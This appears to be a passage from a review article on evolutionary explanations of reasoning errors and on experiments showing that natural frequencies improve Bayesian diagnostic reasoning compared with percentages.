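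Polonioli (2015), in *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, agrees with Gigerenzer's side that people should be judged by whether they achieve their goals rather than by whether they obey formal rules. But he argues that people often fail by this standard too, both in practical matters and in forming true beliefs. His examples include people's assessments of themselves and their attempts to catch liars. These failures count strongly against the view that the errors occur only in the laboratory, but they are compatible with the mismatch argument, which predicts mistakes in modern life wherever the relevant conditions have changed.

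### Objections to the argument

So little is known about how people's distant ancestors judged risks that one can invent an evolutionary story for almost any error. The legal scholar Sunstein (2022), in *On the limited policy relevance of evolutionary explanations*, gives the example of optimism. One can explain excessive optimism by saying that it once helped people to perform better and survive, but one could also have explained excessive pessimism by saying that it once led them to take precautions. He quotes an exasperated Tversky: "Listen to evolutionary psychologists long enough, and you'll stop believing in evolution!" Lloyd and colleagues reply that a "just-so story" is only a hypothesis that nobody has tested yet, and that every hypothesis starts out untested.

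A hypothesis gains little from fitting results that people already knew about. As Samuels and colleagues acknowledge, Kahneman and Tversky had already discovered that many answers improve when questions are put in terms of frequencies. An evolutionary explanation of the improvement therefore has to predict something further that its rivals do not.

The objection also affects some versions of the argument more than others. We can be sure that prehistoric people did not read percentages even if we know very little about their lives. But to explain excessive fear by the fact that some errors do more harm than others, we have to know roughly how dangerous the predators were and how harmful a needless escape was.

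A second difficulty is that a new format might help only by making the task easier. Most people find it easier to multiply with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones, and nobody thinks that the human mind evolved to use Arabic numerals. If counts leave people with less arithmetic to do, they should help regardless of what our ancestors were used to. Defenders can reply that how easy a task is depends on the mind doing it. Recognising a face takes far more computation than dividing 391 by 17, yet most people find it much easier, presumably because of how their brains evolved. But this reply works only if somebody measures a task's difficulty separately from how often people get it right. One could compare two formats that require the same arithmetic, only one of which resembles what people met in the ancestral environment. If people answer correctly more often with that format, easier arithmetic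 cannot be the reason.

A way of judging could have helped people to survive without giving them true beliefs. Boudry and colleagues use superstition as an example. If overlooking a real cause did more harm than believing in an imaginary one, selection may have left people too ready to see causes, and so prone to false beliefs such as that black cats bring bad luck. Selection does not even have to benefit the individual. A bee that stings an intruder may die, but its sisters share three-quarters of its genes, so stinging can spread if it saves enough of them.

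One can answer that accuracy is often useful. A forager who misjudges which valley has more food will go hungry, whichever valley she overrates. This is a good reason to expect accurate judgements about things that people's ancestors met often, when the results came quickly and mistakes in either direction did about equal harm, but it gives no reason to expect accuracy about rare dangers.

### Does an adaptive origin make a judgement rational?

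Even if a mismatch explains an error, that doesn't settle whether the person who makes it is being irrational. Cosmides and Tooby think the rules of probability are the wrong test. In their view, a mechanism can be rational only relative to a goal, and the right goal is to solve the problem natural selection shaped it to solve, using the information available then. Mathematicians and scientists developed their rules for other purposes, which had no part in shaping the mind.

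They illustrate this with a bird that can look for food in two places. Both provide 200 seeds a day on average, but one is steady and the other varies between 50 and 400. A bird that needs 100 seeds to survive until tomorrow should choose the steady place. A bird that needs 300 should choose the variable one, because it will almost certainly starve at the steady one. The averages alone give no reason for either choice.

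However, this standard cannot replace probability theory altogether. The bird chooses well only if it is roughly right about how much the food supply varies. And as Samuels and colleagues point out, Cosmides and Tooby use Bayes's theorem to mark people's answers to diagnosis problems. Without it, they could not claim that presenting information as counts restores good statistical reasoning.

Boudry and colleagues object that the adaptationist defence gives people credit that belongs to evolution, which they call a locus shift. Some cicadas emerge every 17 years, and because 17 is a prime number, predators with shorter cycles rarely coincide with them, but this does not show that cicadas understand prime numbers. Baseball players catch a ball by running so that the angle at which they see it stays constant. Most don't know they do this, and they are poor at predicting where the ball will land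 if they have to stand still. Boudry and colleagues say that such players are neither rational nor irrational, because they are acting automatically.

They apply the same reasoning to mistakes. Pinker argues that the gambler's fallacy would rarely be a fallacy in a world without casinos. They answer that it is still a fallacy where casinos exist. Someone watching an unfamiliar machine produce black and white balls may reasonably expect a pattern. But an experienced roulette player has all the evidence he needs that each spin is independent of the others. If he keeps betting on overdue numbers after taking a statistics course and inspecting the wheel closely, he is reasoning badly, even though his instincts were useful to early humans.

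On this view, we should assess a person's judgement by what she was in a position to know. That seems the right standard for blame, and it excuses someone who has never had the chance to learn that percentages mislead her. It is less useful for deciding whether her judgement is flawed, because an answer of 95% to the diagnosis problem is just as wrong when she could not have known better.

Samuels and colleagues think that the two camps hardly disagree about how rational people are. Kahneman and Tversky's central claims are that many intuitive judgements of probability are wrong and that heuristics explain many of the mistakes. These are compatible with the evolutionary psychologists' central claims, that many such judgements are right and that evolved mechanisms explain many of the successes. The conflict comes from exaggerations, such as the suggestion that untrained people have nothing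 but faulty heuristics, or Gigerenzer's remark that "we need not necessarily worry about human rationality". Samuels and colleagues point out that Gigerenzer has tried to improve doctors' diagnoses by teaching them to convert percentages into frequencies, which would be pointless if nothing were wrong with their diagnoses.

Samuels and colleagues reach the same verdict when they judge mechanisms by accuracy, using the anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between proper and actual domains. A mechanism's proper domain is the information it evolved to process, and its actual domain is all the information that now triggers it. For the insects looking for water, light from ponds is in the proper domain, while light from solar panels is only in the actual one. Both camps accept that people make many errors in the actual domain. Evolutionary psychologists add that people are accurate in the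 proper domain, and Samuels and colleagues say that the heuristics and biases programme has made no claim about accuracy there.

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1972 that everyday life fails to teach people how samples behave. If everyday events such as births belong to the proper domain of whatever people use to judge frequencies, then this claim applies to the proper domain and contradicts the evolutionary psychologists. The two sides may therefore agree on how often people go wrong today and still disagree about whether people would have done better in the ancestral environment.

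Samuels and colleagues list other remaining disagreements, including whether it makes sense to give a probability to a single event. Gigerenzer has argued that if the frequentists are right, judgements about single events cannot break the rules of probability. Samuels and colleagues reply that participants would still be making a mistake by answering a meaningless question, like someone who answers "yes" to "Is Linda taller than?" instead of "Huh?" People who thought the question meaningless but felt obliged to answer would also presumably answer roughly at random, whereas participants in these experiments consistently make the same errors.

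Sunstein argues that, for public policy, the origin of an error matters much less than the harm it does. He imagines two countries, Darwinia and Durkheimia, whose people are equally overoptimistic and equally prone to judge risks by what comes to mind. Darwinians evolved these tendencies, while Durkheimians learned them from their culture. It is not clear that the two governments should act differently. Sunstein says that evolved errors are not necessarily harder to correct, and that cultural ones are not necessarily easy to correct. He makes an exception for explanations that help show why an error is common in some places and rare in others, since a policy that works in one country might then fail in another.

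Lloyd and colleagues are more hopeful about the practical value of evolutionary explanations, because these can suggest remedies that nobody would otherwise have tried. The researchers who put white borders on solar panels began by asking what the insects evolved to look for. Their view is compatible with most of what Sunstein says. An evolutionary hypothesis may lead a psychologist to try giving doctors counts instead of percentages. If the doctors' diagnoses then improve, a hospital has reason to adopt the change even if the hypothesis is false.

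## How counting cases makes Bayesian problems easier

If percentages cause base-rate neglect, people should be able to solve the diagnosis problem when they are given the same facts as counts. In a group of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5%, or about 50, also test positive. Only one of the about 51 people who test positive is ill, so the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease is about 1 in 51, or 2%.

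### The arithmetic of counting

Solving the problem in percentages takes a subtraction, two multiplications, an addition and a division. With counts, the subtraction and both multiplications drop out, because the 50 are already people who are both healthy and positive. All that remains is

share of positive people who are ill = ill and positive ÷ (ill and positive + healthy and positive)

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) illustrates this with an old doctor in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people in her life, and 10 of them had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, the chance that he has the disease is 8 ÷ (8 + 95), or 7.8%. The doctor needs only the 8 and the 95 to work this out. Someone who remembers such counts can neglect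 the base rate, here 10 in 1,000, without making a mistake, because it has already affected the counts. The 95 is large because the doctor saw so many people without the disease.

The doctor's method works only if she took cases as they came. Suppose a researcher instead recruits 100 ill people and 100 healthy ones, and finds the symptom in 80 of the ill and about 10 of the healthy. If he applies the doctor's method, he will get 80 ÷ 90, or 89%. He is also using counts, but making the groups equal removed the information about how common the disease is, and he has to put it back by multiplying. In the diagnosis problem, rescaling both groups to 100 gives 100 ill people among the 105 who test positive, or 95%, which was the most common wrong answer at Harvard.

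Percentages that describe a class, such as "80% of women with breast cancer test positive", have the same drawback as probabilities about one woman, so Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted that they would be just as hard to use. They tested this on 15 students at the University of Konstanz, who together made 540 judgements from each kind of information. The students reached 60 Bayesian solutions from the class percentages and 66 from the single-person probabilities.

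The doctor's counts apply only where the disease is about as common as it was among her 1,000 people. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) quotes figures from Germany's public health institute for a rapid coronavirus test that detects 80% of infections and gives a false positive to 2% of uninfected people. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, 2% of positive results are correct, but if 1,000 in 10,000 are infected, 82% are. A doctor who counted cases when infections were rare and ignored the change in the base rate would greatly underestimate the chance that a positive result is correct during an epidemic.

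### Fifteen problems in four versions

In their main experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes's theorem. They wrote 15 problems, including the cab problem and one about mammograms, and prepared four versions of each. Each version gave the numbers either as probabilities about one person or as natural frequencies, and included either three pieces of information (the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate) or two (how many people test positive, and how many are both ill and positive). Each student solved every problem in two versions, a week apart, and wrote down their working. To exclude lucky guesses, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as Bayesian only if the number was right and the working showed a valid method.

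| | Three pieces of information | Two pieces of information |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16% | 28% |
| Natural frequencies | 46% | 50% |

The researchers had predicted roughly this pattern, because going from three pieces of information to two saves several steps with probabilities but hardly any with counts. The version with three probabilities was also the hardest in all 15 problems.

The results in the right-hand column are harder to explain by the amount of arithmetic. A student given two probabilities has to divide 0.8% by 10.3%, and a student given two counts has to see that the answer is 8 out of 103, yet the count version produced nearly twice as many correct solutions. But the questions also differed. The probability version asked how likely it was that one woman had cancer, while the count version asked how many women in a new group had it and left a space for the answer as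 "__ out of __".

The most common mistake across all four versions, making up 14% of answers, was to give the share of the whole population that was both ill and positive, such as 8 in 1,000 instead of 8 in 103. People who do this account for the base rate but forget the false positives. Other students repeated the detection rate, which ignores the base rate. In the versions with three pieces of information, students did this 67 times with probabilities and 36 times with counts, so counts reduced this form of base-rate neglect but did not eliminate it.

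Some students found good methods of their own for working with probabilities. One drew a beam, cut a piece from each end to stand for the true and false positives, and compared the pieces. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also describe a shortcut for when the disease is rare, the test detects nearly everyone who has it and most positive results are false. One can then divide the base rate by the false positive rate, an easy calculation that few people would recognize as the right one. In the diagnosis problem, 0.1% ÷ 5% gives 2%.

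### Taking the diagnosis problem apart

Cosmides and Tooby tried to find out which features of a counting problem make it easier to solve. They ran eight experiments on the Harvard problem with Stanford students. They gave each version to 25 students, so each student's answer accounts for four percentage points of a result.

When the problem had its original wording, 12% of the students answered correctly and 56% answered "95%". Another version gave the problem as counts: 1 in every 1,000 Americans has the disease, the test always detects it, and 50 of every 1,000 healthy people test positive. This version also included the detection and false positive rates as percentages, and students had to work out how many people who test positive will actually have the disease. Of those who read it, 56% were right. In another group, whose members first had to answer questions such as how many people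 were ill and how many were healthy but tested positive, 76% were right.

In the second and third experiments, Cosmides and Tooby took the percentages out. Without any help from extra questions, 76% of 50 students now answered correctly, compared with 60% of the 50 who saw counts and percentages together. (These were not quite natural frequencies, since the 50 false positives came from 1,000 healthy people and not from 999. With such a rare disease this hardly matters, but with a common one the same wording would mislead people in the way that equal groups do.)

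In the fourth experiment the disease was more common, at 1 in 100, and students were given 100 printed squares representing people. They had to circle those who were ill, fill in those who tested positive, and then answer the question. Their score was the highest of all, at 92%, or 84% if two students who forgot that the ill person would test positive are not counted as correct. Students who received the picture already filled in scored 76%, no better than those who had only words. Drawing the picture evidently made people work out who belonged to which group. Drawing it correctly also completed most of the problem, because the student then only had to count about six squares.

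The next two experiments went back to percentages to test whether clearer wording was enough. When the problem gave the detection rate and explained what a false positive was, 36% of students answered correctly. That is three times the original 12%, so unclear wording explained part of the gap between 12% and 76%, but not most of it. Seven of the nine successful students wrote out their working, and all seven had imagined a population and counted the people in it. The only student who tried to use Bayes's formula answered 99.905%. Telling students that the people tested were a random sample did not reliably raise the share of correct answers.

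The sixth experiment also tested two possible explanations for the answer of 95%. Students might have assumed, lacking better information, that the person had a 50% chance of being ill before the test. Or they might have thought that a false positive rate of 5% means that 5% of positive results are wrong. Both ideas lead to an answer of about 95%. Cosmides and Tooby therefore changed the false positive rate to 40%, so that the first idea would give 71% and the second 60%. One student answered 71%, and 15 of the 25 answered 60%. Most of these students seem to have misunderstood the term "false positive rate" and then reasoned correctly from that misunderstanding, rather than ignoring the base rate. But this cannot be the full explanation, since about three in ten students still answered 95% after clearer wording had ruled out the misreading.

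In the last two experiments, Cosmides and Tooby varied the facts and the question separately. They then combined the results of comparable versions.

| | Facts given as counts | Facts given as percentages |
|---|---|---|
| "How many people who test positive…?" | 73% | 59% |
| "What is the chance that a person…?" | 56% | 38% |

Giving counts instead of percentages helped even when the question was still about one person. Changing the question to one about how many people helped slightly more, even when the information was still in percentages. This comparison slightly favours percentages, because even those versions gave the base rate as 1/1000 instead of 0.1%. Asking students to imagine a sample of 1,000 people made no difference.

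### Averages over many studies

Other researchers have usually found much lower rates of success. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 results from 30 papers. Natural frequencies improved performance on average, but many people still failed. McDowell and Jacobs's fuller analysis, published in 2017, found averages of 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) takes these averages as its starting point.

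People are six times as likely to solve a Bayesian problem when it is stated in counts rather than probabilities, but three in four still get it wrong. McDowell and Jacobs also found that counts helped less when both versions of a problem came with a visual aid.

*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) puts the typical rate of correct answers with natural frequencies at 20% to 50%, depending on the task. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's results fall within this range, and Cosmides and Tooby's 76% is well above it. Cosmides and Tooby's participants attended a highly selective university, and their problem was relatively easy. The test never missed an ill person, so anyone who imagined 1,000 people had only to add the 1 ill person to the about 50 healthy people who tested positive.

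### Why people fail with counts

Weber and colleagues suspected that many people who receive counts don't use them. They gave two problems to 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics. In one problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin, all 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the 99,990 others. The other problem concerned drunk drivers and accidents. Each student received one problem in probabilities and the other in natural frequencies. The natural-frequency versions asked for a "proportion", which could be written as "5%" or "10 out of 200", and the students had to show their calculations.

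When problems gave counts, 49% of students converted them to probabilities before calculating. Only 9% of these students reached the right answer, compared with 61% of those who kept the counts. The overall success rate was 36% for problems that gave counts and 20% for problems that gave probabilities.

Weber and colleagues attribute this to habit. German schools teach probability mainly through percentages and fractions, and people often stick to a method they have practised even when an easier one is available. In an experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, people learned a complicated way of measuring out water with three jars. Most kept using it on problems that had a simpler solution, and many failed to solve problems where only the simpler method worked.

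The students chose their own methods, so perhaps the better mathematicians kept the counts and would have done well anyway. This is less likely because students preparing to teach at academic secondary schools solved 50% of the problems, compared with 21% for the rest, but were no more likely to calculate with counts. The experiment may have encouraged switching to probabilities, however, since students were either shown a tree diagram or told to draw one, and German textbooks use tree diagrams to teach probabilities. About four in ten of the students who kept the counts still got the answer wrong.

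Some of those remaining failures may come from having to combine even simple steps. Johnson and Tubau note that a standard problem in natural frequencies requires people to pick out one number and add two others, which children can do. But they cite Ayal and Beyth-Marom's *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, which found that success drops sharply when a problem needs more than one operation, even if each is simple.

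### What practice changes

If people fail because the task is unfamiliar, they should improve by doing it. *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* (Pighin, Ghin and Tentori, 2026) tested this online with 256 adults in the United Kingdom, whose average age was 43. Every problem described 100 people in natural frequencies. In one, 10 people are ill and 8 of them test positive, as do 9 of the 90 healthy people, so 8 of the 17 who test positive are ill. Some participants had to say how many people with a positive result were ill, and others how many with a negative result were healthy.

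Participants solved four problems on the first day. The next day they practised on six new ones and then solved the original four again. They solved those four once more 8 to 10 days later. During practice, one group saw plain text and never learned whether their answers were right. A second group saw the key words and numbers highlighted, and a third also watched a short animation that sorted the 100 people into groups. Both of these groups learned after each problem whether their answer was right.

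Before the practice, 32% to 49% of answers were correct, depending on the group. This rose to 54% to 74% immediately afterwards and was 54% to 67% about a week later. People also did about as well on the kind of question they had not practised. Neither highlighting nor animation gave a consistent advantage. Among people who saw only plain text and worked on positive results, success rose from 35% to 60% and was still 59% at the end.

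This group had improved without anyone telling them the right answers, which suggests that some people who fail at first can work out what the question requires if they meet it often enough. But the tests reused the same four sets of numbers, so participants may have become familiar with those problems, and nobody had to solve one in percentages. In the first test, nearly half of the wrong answers about positive results fitted none of the mistakes earlier researchers had described. Some people gave answers like "10 out of 517" for a population of 100. They seem not to have understood how the numbers were related, and were not neglecting the base rate in any recognisable way.

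### How doctors do

Doctors get practice interpreting real test results, but these usually come as percentages. Hefter and colleagues therefore used percentages in the eight diagnostic problems they gave to 30 doctors and 56 students of psychology and medicine. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of participants got it wrong. The hardest problem concerned a laboratory test for coronavirus, and only two of the 30 doctors solved it.

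Participants also rated how certain they were of each answer, from 0 to 4. The researchers counted the rating as positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong, then averaged the results. The doctors scored −0.55 and the students −0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, the ratings for wrong answers added up to more than those for right answers, which suggests that many people held a mistaken belief about what test results mean and were not just guessing. The 19 specialists and senior doctors scored −0.15, compared with −1.24 for the 11 junior doctors. Experience may have taught the senior doctors to consider how common a disease is, or doctors who reason well may be promoted more often. The groups are too small to give strong support to either explanation.

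None of these problems used counts, so the study cannot show whether counts would have helped. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes another study that partly tested this. Only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out from probabilities how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. After they learned to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% could. That 87% is far above the average for people who are simply given a problem in counts, but these doctors had also had a lesson.

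### Does success with counts show Bayesian reasoning?

Cosmides and Tooby concluded from their experiments that people may be good intuitive statisticians after all. Later evidence supports the more modest claim that counts help people in most studies, often a good deal. Even with counts, only about a quarter of people solve the problem. We would expect more to succeed if every human mind contained a mechanism that turns counts into Bayesian answers.

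Cosmides and Tooby partly answer this objection by pointing out that many languages have very few number words, so no mechanism can have evolved to read a sentence like "50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive". In their view, the Stanford students used what they had learned at school to convert such sentences into a form that an older mechanism could handle. People who fail on paper may therefore have failed at this conversion. This is possible, but it also weakens the evidence from people who succeed on paper, because their success may owe more to schooling than to the older mechanism. To separate the two, researchers would have to let people see the cases and not just read about them.

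A correct answer may also require less reasoning when the problem is given in counts. Someone who solves it in percentages has to combine the base rate with the evidence from the test. With counts, whoever compiled the numbers has already done this, so the solver only has to pick the right groups and compare them. Her answer agrees with Bayes's theorem even if she could not have done the first step herself. That may have been enough for people who could remember the cases they had seen, but a doctor who reads that a test misses 20% of infections and that 1 patient in 2,000 is infected has to construct the counts before she can use them. Weber and colleagues found that people can do this but seldom try. When the problem came in probabilities, only 18% of their students turned these into counts, even though the introduction had mentioned a sample of 10,000 or 100,000 people. Of those who did,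 53% were right, compared with 13% of those who did not.

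## Why counts help: an evolved capacity or a clearer view of the sets

Psychologists agree that counts make the diagnosis problem easier but disagree about why. Cosmides and Tooby think natural selection gave people a mechanism for reasoning with counts. Their critics think counts help because they show which groups of people are part of which others, and that anything else that shows this will also help. If the critics are right, percentages would be hard for almost any mind, whatever kind of information its ancestors were used to.

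### The evolutionary case

The argument for an evolved mechanism starts from the fact that hunters could count their successes but could not observe the probability of success. Brase, Cosmides and Tooby (1998), in *Individuation, Counting, and Statistical Inference*, point out that our ancestors had no organised way of collecting statistics and relied on what they saw themselves and what a few companions told them. Natural selection cannot shape a mechanism to use a kind of information that did not regularly exist. If people have an evolved mechanism for judging probability, it should therefore work on counts.

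People also met events one at a time. For example, a woman looking for apples in a dense forest can often see the colour of a fruit before its shape. Of the 36 trees she has passed, 12 were apple trees, 9 of them with red fruit, and 24 were other trees, 4 of them with red fruit. Like the old doctor in the society without writing, she can work out without the base rate that red fruit has meant apples 9 times out of 13.

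She could remember this as "69%", but Brase and colleagues give several reasons why she would do better to keep the counts. If the next tree with red fruit is an apple tree, 9 out of 13 becomes 10 out of 14, whereas someone who remembers only the 69% can't tell how far to raise it. The counts also show how much evidence she has. Two out of three and 200 out of 300 are the same percentage, but the second is a much safer guide. And if she comes to suspect that red fruit means apples only near the river, she can sort the same trees again by where they stood. (For this she has to remember individual trees, since the totals alone would not be enough.)

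These are equally good reasons for a forager and a modern statistician to use counts, so they don't show that selection produced a mechanism for doing so. Brase and colleagues find some support for an evolved mechanism in bumblebees, which accurately judge uncertain food supplies with tiny nervous systems. Some kind of statistical ability can evidently evolve, though a bee's may have little in common with what a student does with a written problem.

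### Two versions of the claim

Cosmides and Tooby propose that some of the mind's mechanisms "take frequency information as input and produce frequencies as output", and that the output agrees at least partly with Bayes's theorem. With Brase, they later argued that people have to divide what they see into separate things before they can count, and that they do this most readily with whole objects. They therefore predicted that the mechanism would work well on apples and badly on, say, views of apples from the left. In their experiments, people did better when the solution required counting whole objects, and worse when it required counting inseparable aspects of objects.

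That result is among the best evidence for an evolved capacity, because the researchers derived it from a theory about how people perceive objects and would have had no reason to expect it from the arithmetic. It isn't conclusive, since people may also find aspects of objects harder to sort into groups than whole objects.

Another experiment is evidence against the specialised mechanism. A person who follows Bayes's theorem gives equal weight to the base rate and the evidence. Griffin and Buehler tested this in 1999 with the engineers and lawyers problem, presenting the base rate through counting and asking how many of ten descriptions would belong to engineers. Barbey and Sloman report in *Base-rate respect* that participants gave the base rate a weight of 0.62 and the description 0.39. Counts made people use the base rate more, but did not make them combine it with the evidence as the theorem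 requires. A defender of the mechanism could answer that only the base rate came as counts, and that a personality sketch is not the kind of input the mechanism needs.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made a weaker claim, that a method of calculation works only on numbers in a suitable format. Natural frequencies suit the old doctor's short method. The two researchers also thought that the human mind had evolved with counts, but in a reply published with Barbey and Sloman's article, they wrote that their predictions came solely from the calculations and that thinking about evolution had only helped them find the right questions. If counts turn out to help only because they shorten the arithmetic, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's predictions still hold, but Cosmides and Tooby's mechanism loses its main support.

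### The nested sets account

On the nested sets account, percentages are hard because they hide how the groups are related. Suppose 80% of women with breast cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of women without it. The two percentages refer to different groups, and neither shows the size of its group. With counts, one can see that the same eight women are among both the 10 who are ill and the 103 who test positive. Barbey and Sloman think that anyone who sees this can solve the problem using a general ability to reason about sets.

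They combine this with a theory that people think in two ways. In quick, associative thinking, people go straight from a positive test to the disease. In slower thinking, they follow rules, including rules about sets, but they often don't think this way until something draws their attention to the sets. Sloman had found an example that involves no statistics. People who read that all flowers are susceptible to thrips, a kind of insect, were not certain that all roses are, even if they believed that roses are flowers. They were certain when the argument also stated that roses are flowers.

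Gigerenzer and Hoffrage answered that this account merely rephrases their own. Their 1995 formula already divided the size of a group by the size of a larger group containing it. They had also predicted the results for shorter problems and for class percentages. Brase and Hill complain in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (2015) that critics have reinvented the idea at least four times, under names such as the "subset principle" and the "partitive formulation". They acknowledge that Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1983 that frequencies help people see how classes are related, but say that the two never developed this into a theory.

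The reply is largely right about Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, whose theory makes nearly the same predictions as its supposed rival. It does not protect Cosmides and Tooby's stronger claim, which experiments can test separately. If counts help only by making the sets visible, people should do as well with any other presentation that shows the sets, even one that concerns a single person or contains nothing to count. If people have a mechanism for counts, thinking of the numbers as counts should help them even when the sets are already clear.

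### Chances instead of people

Girotto and Gonzalez (2001), whose experiments Barbey and Sloman review, tried to show the sets without mentioning a population. They told 80 students at the University of Provence that a person had 4 chances out of 100 of being infected. Three of these 4 chances went with a positive test, as did 12 of the 96 chances of not being infected. The right answer for the chance of infection given a positive test is therefore 3 out of 15.

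Some students had to fill in the chances that Pierre, who had tested positive, was infected, and only 8% were right. Others had to state how many of Pierre's 100 chances went with a positive test, and then how many of those went with infection, and 43% were right. When the problem described people instead of chances, the results were 18% and 58%. The form of the question made far more difference than whether the numbers referred to chances or people. People could evidently reason about a single person if the question led them to the right two groups.

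But Pierre is tested only once, so it is unclear what his 100 chances are. Readers may imagine 100 people like him. In 2008 Brase gave people similar problems and asked them afterwards how they had thought about the numbers. Those who had taken the chances as frequencies did better than those who had taken them as probabilities, although both groups had read the same text. Brase also found that people gave more right answers when the problems used ordinary counts instead of chances. Brase and Hill argue that the French experiment showed the same tendency but was too small to establish the difference.

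Brase's result suggests that thinking in counts helps, but it doesn't establish that the advantage is inherited. The participants chose their own interpretations, so those who were better at such problems may also have been more inclined to picture a group. Picturing a group may also make the sets visible. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage pointed out that chances use the same whole numbers as natural frequencies, so the French result can't distinguish the effect of a clearer view of the sets from that of easier arithmetic.

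### Clearer words

Counts can also be arranged so badly that they hardly help. In one of Girotto and Gonzalez's versions, students read that 84 of the 96 uninfected people did not test positive, and had to work out that 12 did. Only 35% solved the problem, compared with 53% of those who were given the 12. When the counts came from separate samples and did not fit inside one another, nobody solved it. This is not evidence against either side, because Gigerenzer and Hoffrage never claimed that such counts would help.

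Macchi (2000), whom Barbey and Sloman also discuss, varied whether the text of a problem divided a population into groups and then divided those groups. When it did, 40% of people solved the problem with counts and 33% with probabilities. Without that structure, the figures were 3% and 6%. This appears to be strong evidence for the nested sets account, but Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, point out that Macchi's problems gave the base rate as a count, such as 10 out of 100, which may have encouraged people to turn the other figures into counts too.

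They ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults, varying the wording of problems about medical screening. The usual wording of a problem about Down syndrome is that "12 of every 15 such women" will test positive. The improved wording names both groups in full and introduces the false positives with the phrase "in addition to those 12 women", which hints that the reader will have to add. Natural frequencies produced more right answers than single-event probabilities, but only with the improved wording. The counts were the same in both wordings, so the advantage must depend a good deal on whether readers understand which groups the numbers describe. Earlier experimenters often changed the wording along with the format, so some of the benefit they attributed to counts may have come from clearer sentences.

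### Icons and circles

Pictures allow a more direct comparison, because some show sets without giving people anything to count. Brase worded every problem in chances and varied the picture. Nested or overlapping circles, which show the sets, helped much less than an array of small icons, each representing one case. Circles with dots inside them came in between. Brase had predicted this order from the idea that people have a mechanism for tracking individual objects. If people only needed to see the sets, it's hard to see why circles would help so much less. However, icons also show exactly how large each group is and let people count instead of calculating.

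Circles can still help. When Sloman and colleagues added them to a version of the diagnosis problem stated in percentages, 48% of 25 people solved it, while 20% had solved a similar problem without circles.

In *The effect of iconicity of visual displays on statistical reasoning*, Sirota, Kostovičová and Juanchich (2014) tested whether icons help more when they look more like what they represent. In two experiments with 577 people, they found no benefit. Their best estimate was that more lifelike icons lowered the odds of a right answer by 12%, with a margin of error from a 41% fall to a 32% rise. They concluded that the nested sets account was right, because realism does not make sets clearer. But plain squares are as easy to count as drawings of women, and Brase later found that abstract and realistic icons both helped. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that realism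 matters, but they do not affect Brase's comparison of icons with circles.

Fenwick and colleagues describe a study in which advanced medical students used diagrams that already contained the relevant numbers. The students solved 80% of problems with natural frequencies and 70% to 73% with probabilities. Students who knew the subject needed counts much less once the groups were laid out and most of the arithmetic was done for them.

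### Fewer steps

If counts help by saving work, they should help less when a problem stated in counts still takes a lot of work. In *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, Ayal and Beyth-Marom gave 234 Israeli students the mammogram problem in counts but varied which counts they stated. In the easiest version, students read that 100 women had tested positive and that 92 of these did not have cancer. In the hardest, they had to find the numbers of true and false positives by subtraction and then combine them. When asked how many of 100 women with positive results would have cancer, 55% were right in the easiest version, 21% when the problem needed one more step, and 10% in the hardest.

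In another experiment, 166 students read about a device that picks out fraudulent insurance claims. Each student read the facts in one of two formats and answered in either the same format or the other.

| | Question in counts | Question in percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in counts | 37% | 20% |
| Facts in percentages | 10% | 33% |

Performance depended on whether the facts and the question used the same format. People who worked entirely in percentages did about as well as those who worked entirely in counts, which would be unexpected if the mind had a mechanism that could process only counts. But the problem was unusually simple. It stated that 75% of the claims the device picked out were valid, so the answer was 100 minus 75, and a defender of the mechanism could object that this hardly tests statistical reasoning.

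Cosmides and Tooby had found the opposite. When the facts were given in percentages, their students did better if the question asked how many people were ill. This may be because their problem takes several operations to solve in percentages, so a question about people suggests an easier method. In the insurance problem, such a question only adds a conversion.

Percentages also apply unchanged to a group of any size, a practical advantage that the evolutionary argument leaves out. When Ayal and Beyth-Marom asked about 25 new women instead of 100, the share of right answers to the question in counts fell from 61% to 35%. On the percentage question, the share was 50% for 100 women and 56% for 25. These figures are rough, with only 20 to 27 students in each condition, but the explanation is plausible because only the question in counts required students to convert 8 out of 100 into 2 out of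 25.

Sometimes percentages are better even when the group stays the same. Stegmüller and colleagues, whose work Fenwick and colleagues review, asked how likely it was that a woman both had breast cancer and tested positive. People were more accurate with probabilities than with natural frequencies in three of the five presentations, including tables. A table of percentages can contain the answer in a single cell, while someone reading a table of counts has to find the number of these women and relate it to the total. The result makes much more sense if people do best with whichever format leaves them less to work out. If they preferred counts because their ancestors used them, that preference should have helped here too.

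### Who succeeds

Barbey and Sloman expect good deliberate thinkers to do better, because they are more likely to work out how the sets are related. If people instead use an automatic mechanism for counts, success should depend less on such skills. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer (2014), in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, measured cognitive reflection, a readiness to check the first answer that comes to mind. Cognitive reflection predicted success equally well whether the problem concerned whole objects or arbitrary parts of them. In a second experiment, mental ability and a preference for analytical thinking predicted success with both natural frequencies and single-event probabilities.

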